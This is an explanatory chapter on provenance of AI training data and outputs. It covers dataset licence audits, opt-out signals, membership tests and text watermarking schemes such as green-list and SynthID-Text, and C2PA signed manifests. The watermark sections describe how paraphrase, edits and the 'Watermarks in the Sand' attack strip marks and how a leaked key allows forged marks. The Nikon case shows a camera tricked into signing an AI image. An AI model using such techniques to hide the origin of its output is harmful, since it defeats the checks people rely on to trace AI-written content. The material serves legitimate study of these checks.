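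Public datasets have a different problem, because their licence labels often change as people copy and combine them. Suppose a university team releases 10,000 questions and answers for non-commercial use only. A second team merges them with 30 other datasets and adds the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, intending it to cover the team's own software. Someone uploads the collection to a hosting site with only one licence field and enters "Apache 2.0". A company that searches the site for commercially usable data finds the university's questions. The university never agreed to commercial use, and neither the second team nor the uploader could agree on its behalf.

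In 2023, Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues measured errors in dataset licence labels in the first audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace training data. They traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources and compared the original licences with the labels on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the labels they did give were wrong. About 30% of the datasets still had no specified licence after the team traced them. The licences the team found were often more restrictive than the sites' labels.

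Tracing corrects the label, but it cannot give a company permission that the original creators withheld.

More recent work follows licences from datasets into finished software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), James Jewitt and colleagues examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive terms and released the application under a permissive licence. The group's 2026 follow-up, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined works labelled with permissive licences. These licences usually require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text, but about 96% of the datasets and models lacked it.

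These studies count missing or conflicting terms, so they do not show how often developers trained unlawfully. A fair use needs no licence, and courts have not settled whether a dataset's terms apply to a model trained on it. The 2023 figures also cover only text datasets on particular sites at that time. They are still good evidence that a developer should not rely on a hosting site's label.

### Opt-out signals

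Website owners can publish a signal that they do not want their pages used for training. The oldest such signal is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site. It names crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, and lists which parts of the site each should avoid. A cooperative crawler reads the file before requesting other pages, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

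Other signals travel with the work, such as a flag in an image file's metadata. The flag can still apply when someone reposts a photograph elsewhere, whereas robots.txt covers only its own site. But the flag is lost if the new site strips metadata, as many do to reduce file sizes.

None of these signals reaches copies made before it was added. Suppose a crawler copies a photographer's website on 1 March, and she adds a robots.txt restriction on 1 June. The crawler will detect the restriction on its next visit, but it will not normally go back to the March copy. If a developer downloads that copy from a public archive in September, the developer's software never contacts her website, so it does not detect the restriction.

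European Union law gives such signals legal effect. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online works, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

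The directive lets a miner keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. So in the example, a mining company that lawfully copied the photographs in March could keep its copies after the photographer reserved her rights in June. The developer's position in September is less clear because downloading the archive makes a new copy. The photographer could argue that her reservation applies to that copy, even though the developer did not take it from her site.

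In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset. The picture agency's website prohibited automated copying in ordinary prose. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION, judging whether the prohibition was machine-readable by the technology available in 2021. On that reasoning, the copy would remain lawful even if software today can understand the prohibition.

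News publishers suing OpenAI reject this allocation of the burden. They argue that US copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that failing to block a crawler does not grant it an implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They add that they did object, through terms of use, blocked crawlers and the lawsuits. If they are right, the lack of an opt-out signal does not show that a publisher gave permission. Under the EU rule, by contrast, copying can be lawful because no reservation was in place on the day it happened.

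Website owners have added restrictions quickly. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that, within a year, robots.txt restrictions spread to more than 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and to more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Restrictions in terms of service covered 45% of C4. A later study, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025.

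C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019. The restrictions measured by Longpre and colleagues limit new crawls of those websites, but people who already had C4 kept its text. A newcomer that respects the restrictions may therefore have less text to train on than a company that crawled earlier.

### Irrevocable licences

A licence can also protect users if the rights holder later changes their mind. A photographer who releases a picture under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they give credit and meet a few other conditions. The licence is irrevocable, so people keep the rights they already have even if she stops distributing the picture or offers later versions on stricter terms.

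Suppose a developer downloads the picture in March and the photographer changes the notice on her website to "all rights reserved" in June. The developer may still use the picture in July if it keeps to the licence's conditions, because the new notice does not withdraw the licence. Someone who gets the picture from the developer in August also receives the licence, because the photographer's original offer extends to every later recipient.

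Making open licences irrevocable makes sense because people build on open works. An encyclopaedia could hardly use thousands of free photographs if any photographer could later demand the removal of theirs. People can, however, withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time.

Even an irrevocable licence gives no rights if the person who granted it did not own the copyright, however long the label has been on the page. The licence also ends automatically for a user who breaks its conditions. If that user corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it, the licence resumes from the date of the correction, but the photographer can still seek a remedy for the earlier breach. US law also lets many authors terminate their own grants after about 35 years, even if the contract says otherwise. If the picture shows Lena, she keeps her data protection rights whatever the photographer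 has agreed to.

The developer also needs evidence of the licence. If the photographer's website now reads "all rights reserved", a dated copy of the old page could prove the licence the developer relied on.

### Proving that a model learned from a work

Authors have the opposite problem, because they have to prove that a developer trained on their work when the developer may not disclose its training data. An author can plant a mark in a work before publication and later look for its effects in the model, which is provenance binding, or apply a statistical test to an unmarked work after training, which is inference.

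A planted mark can be a random string of characters. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a test that limits the risk of a false accusation:

1. The author generates 1,000 random strings in the same way.
2. She picks one at random, puts it in her published texts, and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. After a developer releases a model, she measures how well the model predicts each string.
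4. She ranks the strings from best predicted to worst.

If the model never saw her texts, the published string is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 strings, so its chance of being in the top 10 is 10/1,000, or 1%. If she accuses the developer only when the string ranks in the top 10, her false-positive rate is therefore 1%. In general, if she accepts any of the top *r* places among *N* strings, the rate is *r*/*N*. She does not need to know how the model works.

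The calculation is valid only if the author makes the random choice in step 2 before the model is trained on her work. She cannot pick a string afterwards on the grounds that the model predicts it well. To convince a court, she would also need to show that she chose in advance, perhaps by depositing the strings with somebody independent.

A test with a low false-positive rate can still miss uses. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues tested longer invented passages by training a model with 1.3 billion weights. Traps that appeared 100 times went undetected. When the longest traps were repeated 1,000 times, the test ranked a trap from the training data above an unused one three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing. Wei and colleagues had better results with unusual strings that already occurred on the web. They could reliably detect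 strings that appeared at least 90 times in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights.

Most authors cannot repeat a strange passage 1,000 times to mark their work without annoying readers, though a publisher could spread the copies over many web pages. Developers often remove repeated text before training, which would also remove the marks. Authors also cannot add marks to copies that pirate libraries took years ago.

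Membership tests try to determine whether a model was trained on a text, and they don't require the text to be prepared in advance. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text, but a model may predict a book well only because the book is conventional or quotes famous passages. Duan and colleagues compared several membership tests in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that most did barely better than guessing. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues used much stronger tests, which involved training many comparison models, but the AUC was still below 0.7 in practical settings, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

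Some earlier tests had seemed more accurate because of a design flaw. Researchers had often compared older texts from the training data with texts written after training ended, so a program could tell the two groups apart by dates and topics without using the model.

Zhang and colleagues explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that to know the false-positive rate, an author would need to know how the same model would score her book if it had not trained on it. She could observe that only by retraining the model without the book. Another book is an imperfect substitute because it differs in style, subject and popularity. The 999 unused strings solve this problem for a planted mark because chance alone determined which string was published.

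Even a successful test does not show how a developer acquired a work. A mark may show that a model learned from a particular edition, but purchased and pirated copies of that edition contain the same mark. In *Bartz*, the evidence of acquisition came from file names, catalogues and employees' messages. A magistrate judge in the Meta litigation has likewise ordered the company to name everyone who decided to download or torrent pirate libraries. The judge can learn nothing from the weights about nine terabytes of pirate-library data that Meta deleted, so the order also requires the company to explain how it acquired the data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

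## Watermarks written into AI outputs

An author can plant a random string in a book to find out later whether a model learned from the book. An AI provider can also plant a signal in the text its model writes, so that it can recognise the text when someone posts it elsewhere. The signal is a slight, secret bias in the choice of words. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot this way since 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced text watermarks in 2026.

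A language model gives each token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more, a score called a logit. To turn these scores into probabilities, the software raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. It then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. After "The meeting was long and", for example, "dull" and "tiring" might each have a 50% chance. A watermark makes this draw favour some tokens over others, and a secret key determines which ones.

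### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that many later watermarks build on. With a secret key, it works like this for each new token:

1. The model computes a logit for every possible next token.
2. The software combines the key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
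3. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, called γ, which is often one half.
4. The software adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
5. It turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

Suppose δ is 2, and "tiring" (green) and "dull" (red) each have a 50% chance. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies that token's weight by *e*², or about 7.4, so the chance of "tiring" rises to 7.4/8.4, or 88%. The bias has much less effect where the next word is nearly certain. If "Obama" is red and has a 99.9% chance after "Barack", and a green token has the remaining 0.1%, the green token's chance rises only to about 0.7%.

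A simpler version bans red tokens altogether. A writer without the key would avoid red tokens throughout a 20-token sentence about once in a million times, so the mark is very easy to detect. But the ban would sometimes stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to reconstruct the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens and *g* the number of green ones, the test statistic is:

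*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green, and γ is 0.5. Chance would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Under the normal approximation, about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

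Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 news passages of 200 tokens, written by a model with 1.3 billion weights. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens. The detector flagged 98.4% of the passages at a threshold of *z* = 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. The passages it missed were all in the quarter with the most predictable wording, and were typically ones in which the model had repeated human-written text from memory.

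These error rates are calculated as if each token were a separate coin toss. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography that repeats the name 50 times gets 50 green tokens from a single toss, so the detector should count each repeated phrase only once. Even then, some word sequences are more common than others, so an unlucky key can produce too many false positives. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) tried 50 keys for each setup and kept the one that behaved most like the theory on unmarked text, in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*. They then checked the error rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

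### SynthID-Text and its live test

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software combines a watermarking key with the last four tokens to make a random seed, and uses the seed to compute a score of 0 or 1 for every token in every round. It draws the candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. In each match, the token with the higher score for that round advances, and the software breaks ties at random.

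For example, suppose a two-round tournament has four candidates: "dull", "tiring", "dull" and "useful". In the first round "dull" scores 0 and the other two words score 1, so if "tiring" and "useful" each meet a "dull", both go through. In the second round "tiring" scores 0 and "useful" scores 1, so the model writes "useful". The detector later recomputes the scores of each token in the text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

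Dathathri and colleagues mostly used tournaments of 30 rounds. Running one directly would require more than a billion candidates for each token, so the software instead calculates how the tournament would change the token probabilities.

The tournament affects text quality less than the green-list method, which makes unlikely words somewhat more common. Both candidates in a match are drawn from the model's own probabilities, and their scores are random, so each is equally likely to win across all possible seeds. On average, every token therefore keeps the probability the model gave it.

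To test whether users would notice the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, both in favour of the watermarked model and neither statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference. The watermark made a model with seven billion weights 0.57% slower. It also made answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

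The live test is good evidence that a watermark need not make a chatbot worse, but it did not measure how often the detector recognises a text after someone edits it. The tournament is also not always the best choice. Dathathri and colleagues found its watermark easier to detect than that of Gumbel-max, an older method that uses the key's random numbers to make the draw itself, especially when the text was predictable. But Fernandez and colleagues found that Gumbel-max did better than newer methods, including SynthID-Text, when a model rewrote existing text with ordinary random sampling.

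*Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the watermark for its Claude models on SynthID-Text. The watermark affects only low-stakes choices between words and adds no hidden characters.

### Marking a text after generation

The software can add this kind of watermark only while it is choosing the tokens. Suppose a model wrote a 200-token report in March without a watermark, and its provider introduces a key in June. The key divides the report's tokens into green and red, but about half will be green, as in any unmarked text, and the provider can raise that share only by changing words.

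The provider might look for a different key instead. If it tried 90,000 random keys on the March report, it could expect about one to give a *z* of 4.2 or more. Finding such a key would prove nothing, because the same search would work on a letter from 1850. The provider has to choose the key in advance, as an author does when planting a random string.

Fernandez and colleagues studied the other way to mark an existing text, which is to have a language model rewrite it. The software splits the text into passages and has the model paraphrase each one, with a watermark influencing the choice of words. This produces a new, watermarked text but leaves every copy of the original unmarked.

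Rewriting worked well on books and Wikipedia articles but less well on code, because most changes of wording would stop a program from running correctly. Larger models kept the meaning better, but smaller ones produced stronger watermarks because their next-word predictions are less certain, which leaves more words that can be used to carry the watermark.

Older methods make small changes to a finished text, such as swapping synonyms or inserting invisible characters. Synonym swaps can carry only a bit or two of information per sentence, and anyone can reverse them. Invisible characters are separate from the wording, much like a tag on a file, and are easily lost when someone retypes or cleans up the text.

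### Marks in finished images and recordings

Images and sound differ from text because a program can change them slightly without anyone noticing. A 12-megapixel colour photograph contains 36 million numbers, and raising one of them from 120 to 121 is invisible. A watermarking program can spread a signal over millions of such changes long after someone took the picture. A 200-token text has only 200 choices, and a reader can see every change.

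SynthID also marks images, video and audio. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that Google designed the marks to survive cropping, compression and screenshots. In October 2026 Google opened a public website for checking files, which Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026), the site checks images, video and audio from Google and its partners OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

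A program can add a watermark to a finished file, so the mark does not by itself show who made the content. Suppose a company adds its watermark in June to a portrait that a photographer took in March. A detector will find the mark, which shows that the company marked the file and, if the mark includes a reliable date, when. The same would be true if a competitor's model had generated the portrait. To treat the mark as evidence of origin, people have to trust the company to mark only its own models' output.

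Text watermarks have a similar limit, even when the software adds them during generation. They show that the model chose some of the words. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, points out that the mark can appear on human writing that Claude has edited. If a secretary drafts a letter and asks Claude to polish it, the finished letter may contain the watermark even though the facts, the argument and most of the sentences are the secretary's.

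### Predictable, short and edited text

A text watermark needs places where the model could use any of several words. A model asked for the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, for example, has almost no choice of first word. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that Anthropic says its watermark may fail on short or factual passages.

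Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily have been different. In the marked version, seven of the eight match the key. This is weak evidence, because about one in 28 unmarked paragraphs would match at least seven. Ten such paragraphs with 70 matches out of 80 would be overwhelming evidence, because unmarked text would match that many less than once in a billion times.

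Newer models can be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range further. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts caught about 80% of 200-token watermarked passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured a 98.4% detection rate in 2023, but with a much smaller model and a stricter threshold. OpenAI's detection rate dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

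Edits do so much damage because changing a word also affects how the detector scores the words after it. In SynthID-Text, the scores for each token depend on the four tokens before it, so the detector can recompute them correctly only if all five are intact. If edits change a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that five in a row survive is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In a green-list watermark that also used four previous tokens, the 30 extra green tokens from the earlier example would shrink to about 7, and *z* would fall from 4.2 to about 1. With only one previous token, *z* would still be about 2.4. Real edits often come in clusters, so they leave more of the watermark intact than the same number of random edits would.

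A paraphrase changes more of the wording. *AliMark* (2026) tested the green-list method on passages of 12 sentences, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts. Each of four paraphrasing programs reduced detection from 100% to 0.2% or less. Other designs withstand paraphrasing better. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for models that send each token through only some of their parts. After paraphrasing, the detector identified 34.9% of the watermarked texts from one model and 57.0% from another. It flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts.

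Translation replaces nearly every token, so only a signal tied to the meaning has much chance of surviving it. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) notes that differences in script, word forms and how software splits words also change the evidence. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently when the model wrote in different languages, but this doesn't show that the watermark survives translation, because a German translation of a marked English text is new writing.

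Detection rates are also hard to interpret after translation. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) set its thresholds on unmarked English text, then applied them to paraphrases and to German and French translations. The paper warns that the false-positive rate may no longer be the intended 1% or 5%. If unmarked German text scores higher than unmarked English text, a threshold that wrongly flags 10 in 1,000 English essays might wrongly flag 50 in 1,000 German ones.

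### False positives and forged marks

Where most people write honestly, even a 1% false-positive rate leads to wrong accusations. Suppose 10,000 students hand in 200-token answers, 1,000 of them copied from a watermarked model. At the rates OpenAI measured, the detector catches 800 of the copied answers and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 honest ones, so about a tenth of the flagged students are innocent. If each copier changes a quarter of the words, the detector catches only 170 copied answers, and more than a third of the flagged students are innocent.

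A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer honest students but miss more copied answers. Dathathri and colleagues let their detector leave a text unclassified when its score is inconclusive. This keeps the error rate low on the remaining texts, but the school gets no result for the others.

People can also forge marks. Dathathri and colleagues list forgery and deliberate removal as weaknesses of watermarks in general. The green-list method uses the same key for marking and detection, so anyone who obtains the key can put the provider's mark on a text the model never wrote. Even a genuine mark does not show that a text is unaltered. Inserting the word "not" into a marked paragraph can reverse its meaning while leaving most of the signal intact.

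Providers therefore have a reason to keep their keys secret and limit access to their detectors. A public detector would let people keep editing a text until the mark was gone, but a student accused on the basis of a private one cannot repeat the test. In November 2026 most people could not check a text for Claude's mark (Stellman 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says the company is giving researchers access first and calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

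### Whether a watermark can survive every change

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is at least as good a response to the prompt as the original.
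- The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a series of these changes reaches a wide range of good answers reasonably quickly.

The proof relies on the low false-positive rate that a useful watermark must have. If the detector rarely flags unmarked text, only a small fraction of the good answers to a prompt can count as marked. An attacker who makes enough changes to a marked answer while preserving its quality ends up with something close to a random good answer, which probably has no mark. The attacker doesn't need the key or even have to know which watermark the provider used.

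The theorem concerns the quality of the text, not its meaning. A student who wants an unmarked essay may be happy with a different one that would get the same grade. The theorem is less useful to someone who wants to pass on a particular statement without the watermark, because the final text may say something else.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks. For the green-list method, the average *z*-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to detect the watermark even at a 5% false-positive rate. When GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack, it rated the originals only slightly better.

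*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. The researchers repeatedly changed marked texts, making up to 1,000 small edits or 100 rewrites of a whole document. They asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models always identified the right one, so the changes were far from producing a random good answer. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human opinions. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% once people had rejected results that were worse than the original.

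These experiments show only that the theorem's assumptions failed for the tools available, so they don't refute it. In those 26% of cases, the text lost its watermark but was still recognisable as a version of the original. Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since those tests. The very low detection rates in *AliMark* suggest that the green-list method can fail against ordinary paraphrasing, though the passages tested were short and came from a small model.

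Even a weak watermark can identify text that people copy with few changes, which helps a developer keep its own model's output out of future training data. It also makes large-scale deception harder.

### AI-text detectors and stored outputs

When no watermark is available, a school or newspaper might use an AI-text detector, a program that looks for differences between human and machine writing, often after training on examples of both. It works without the provider's help and on text from any date. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of detection as inferring provenance and watermarking as binding it.

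The weakness of such a detector is its unknown error rate. As with membership tests on unmarked books, no random choice made in advance fixes the false-positive rate. Its makers can only measure how often it is wrong on sample texts, and other writers may differ from the sample. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues that found several detectors biased against people writing in English as a second language. OpenAI told teachers that year that AI detectors did not work. Dathathri and colleagues add that the differences between human and machine writing may shrink as models improve, so makers have to keep retraining their detectors.

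Instead of watermarking, a provider could save everything its model writes and search the collection for a suspicious text. This can work on passages too predictable to carry a watermark, and a search by meaning may also find paraphrases. But the provider has to keep and search people's conversations, which Dathathri and colleagues regard as a privacy problem. Providers would also have to cooperate for a search to cover more than one company's models.

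Lookup works only if the provider saved the output when the model produced it and still has the copy. Suppose a student generates an essay on 1 March, the provider deletes chats after 30 days, and a teacher asks about the essay on 1 May. The provider will find nothing, and it can't recreate the missing copy by giving the model the same prompt again, because random sampling will usually produce a different essay. If the provider adds the student's essay to its collection in May, later searches will find a match, but the match will show only that the provider had the essay in May.

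A match with a genuine old record can also mislead. If a student wrote an essay and asked the chatbot to correct the spelling, the provider's records would contain a nearly identical text. To find out who wrote it, someone would have to read the whole conversation, including what the student typed.

| Method | What must happen when the model writes the text | Common reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
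| Watermark | The software biases the choice of tokens with a key | Short, predictable or heavily edited text |
| AI-text detector | Nothing | Unfamiliar kinds of writers, subjects or models |
| Lookup in stored outputs | The provider saves a copy | Deleted records, other providers, common phrases |

### Texts without a watermark

A text may have no detectable watermark because a person wrote it, because a model wrote it before its provider started marking, or for many other reasons. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 and planned to add older models later. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rollout for ChatGPT began with the European Union, while companies that build on its models can choose marking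 anywhere. A ChatGPT answer to a user in Brazil may therefore be unmarked.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, leave a more lasting gap. The software that draws the tokens adds this kind of text watermark, and people who run a model on their own computers control that software. A developer could try to train a mark into the weights of its next model, as some researchers have done with image generators, but it could not recall or change the copies of earlier models that people already have.

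A negative result from one company's detector is also weak evidence that a text didn't come from another company's model, because each company uses its own key. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, 500 written by people and 500 by machines. Of the machine-written ones, 300 come from a service whose watermark the publisher can check, and the other 200 come from models that don't watermark their output. If the detector catches 80% of the watermarked manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, it flags 245 in total. Of the 755 manuscripts it doesn't flag, 260 are machine-written, or more than a third.

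## Signed origin records and labeling laws

A watermark can show that a certain company's model chose some of the words in a manuscript. A signed record called a manifest can hold a fuller history that a watermark can't, such as who edited the text afterwards. The best-known manifest format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Cameras, editing programs and AI image generators can all attach C2PA manifests, also known as Content Credentials. Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to do so, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

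### How a manifest works

The coalition's technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes how a camera or editing program builds a manifest:

1. The program collects statements about the file, called assertions, such as which camera took the picture or what an editor changed.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and adds it to the assertions. This ties the record to one file.
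3. If someone made the file from other files, it lists these as "ingredients" and links to their manifests.
4. It puts references to all the assertions into a document called a claim and signs the claim with a secret key.
5. It includes the signer's certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms who holds that key.
6. It can also send the signature to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that the signature existed at that moment.

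A program called a validator later checks the hash, the signature and the certificate. C2PA keeps one list of authorities that may issue certificates and another of timestamping services. Any certificate authority that meets C2PA's requirements can join the first list, and C2PA (2025) describes the process. A manifest is "valid" if nobody has changed it since it was signed and its certificate was in force. It is "trusted" only if the certificate also comes from a listed authority.

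### One photograph from camera to newspaper

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street on 1 March. The camera attaches a manifest with the picture's hash, a small preview and a statement that the camera captured the picture.

On 2 March a picture editor uses an AI tool to remove a bystander. The camera's hash no longer matches the file, so the editing program creates a second manifest with a new hash and a statement that AI altered the picture. The program also lists the original as an ingredient, validates the camera's manifest and records the result.

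The newspaper publishes the picture on 3 March and adds an "update manifest", which C2PA provides for new statements about an unchanged picture. If the newspaper had shrunk the picture first, it would have needed a full manifest with a third hash.

A reader's validator can compare the published file with the second hash and confirm that the earlier manifests are intact. It can't check the camera's hash without the original file, although the camera's preview may still show the missing bystander. The newspaper can remove some earlier assertions, such as one giving the photographer's location, but it has to declare the removal in the new manifest.

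C2PA also allows people to create a manifest for an old file. If the newspaper signs a 1985 photograph from its archive today, it can include the statement "taken in 1985", but the timestamp will show today's date. The manifest proves that the newspaper makes this claim today. That may be good evidence if the archive is reliable, but it is weaker than a record signed in 1985.

### What a signature proves

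A valid signature with a trusted timestamp shows that the holder of a particular key had signed statements about a file by a given time, but not that those statements are true or complete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

A signer can therefore mislead people by leaving something out. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used the same key to sign two kinds of manifest. One disclosed that AI had created the image, while the other described the image as edited in a program called PhotoEditor and did not mention AI. The omission required no attack on the cryptography, and C2PA's specification does not require the disclosure. The researchers issued their own certificate, so a validator should not have called the manifest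 "trusted", but a company with a listed certificate could leave out the same fact.

An honest signer can also receive false input. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that ordinary signing software cannot detect whether pixels came from the camera sensor or from a fake video stream. The paper proposes using secure hardware to protect the whole path from sensor to signature. This would stop the fake stream, but the camera could still take and sign a photograph of a computer screen.

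A signature may also leave some of a file's information unprotected. C2PA lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, for instance so that people can later delete a location for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes a photograph's GPS location from the hash. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, inserted a false location into one of the phone's photographs, and a C2PA-certified validator displayed it without detecting the change.

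### Losing and recovering a manifest

Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a picture remove its manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of a picture's origin.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and use the picture to find it. The editing program can embed an invisible watermark that refers to the stored manifest, or the repository can look the picture up by its fingerprint, a set of features computed from the picture that stays similar after small changes. A fingerprint needs no hidden signal, but it can also match a near duplicate.

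If a social network strips the manifest from the flood picture and compresses the file, a reader's software can still read the watermark and download the manifest. But compression has changed the file, so its hash differs from the one in the recovered manifest. The specification requires a validator to reject the match, because the program cannot distinguish a changed picture from a search that returned the wrong manifest. The reader can compare the picture with the preview by eye, which might reveal a missing bystander but not a changed number on a distant sign.

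The recovered manifest is still useful as a lead. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends using watermarks and manifests together, because a mismatch between them gives a reviewer a reason to investigate. If a picture has an AI generator's watermark but its manifest does not mention AI, either the manifest is incomplete or somebody copied the watermark onto a genuine photograph.

Recovery works only if somebody stored the manifest before the picture lost it. If the newspaper kept no copy, it can write a new manifest, but with a new date.

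### The Nikon incident

In August 2025 Nikon introduced a signing service for its Z6III camera, mainly for news organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures. In early September a user, Adam Horshack, found that he could make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken (heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*).

Nikon's Z6III can combine several exposures into one picture. Horshack used this feature to make his camera sign an image from a second Z6III without the signing service. He then converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane to Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a file from the second camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the first camera signed the result and a validator accepted it.

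Nikon suspended the service, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). But the suspension only stopped new users from getting certificates. Photographers who already had one could still sign images. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

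The signature on the pug picture was as genuine as those on real photographs from the same camera, because Horshack had not stolen a key or broken the cryptography. Revoking the camera's certificate therefore put all of those signatures in doubt.

### Which signatures survive revocation

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, sets the rules for earlier signatures. Suppose an authority revokes a camera's certificate with effect from 15 November. The table shows what happens to four pictures if the validator checks for revocation.

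| Picture | Trusted timestamp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph signed on 3 September | 3 September | Can survive |
| AI image that the camera was tricked into signing on 10 September | 10 September | Can survive |
| Genuine photograph signed on 3 September | None | Rejected |
| Any picture signed on 20 November | 20 November | Rejected |

The photograph without a timestamp fails validation because the validator cannot determine whether the camera signed it before or after the revocation. The photographer cannot fix this by adding a timestamp in December, which would show only that the signature existed by then.

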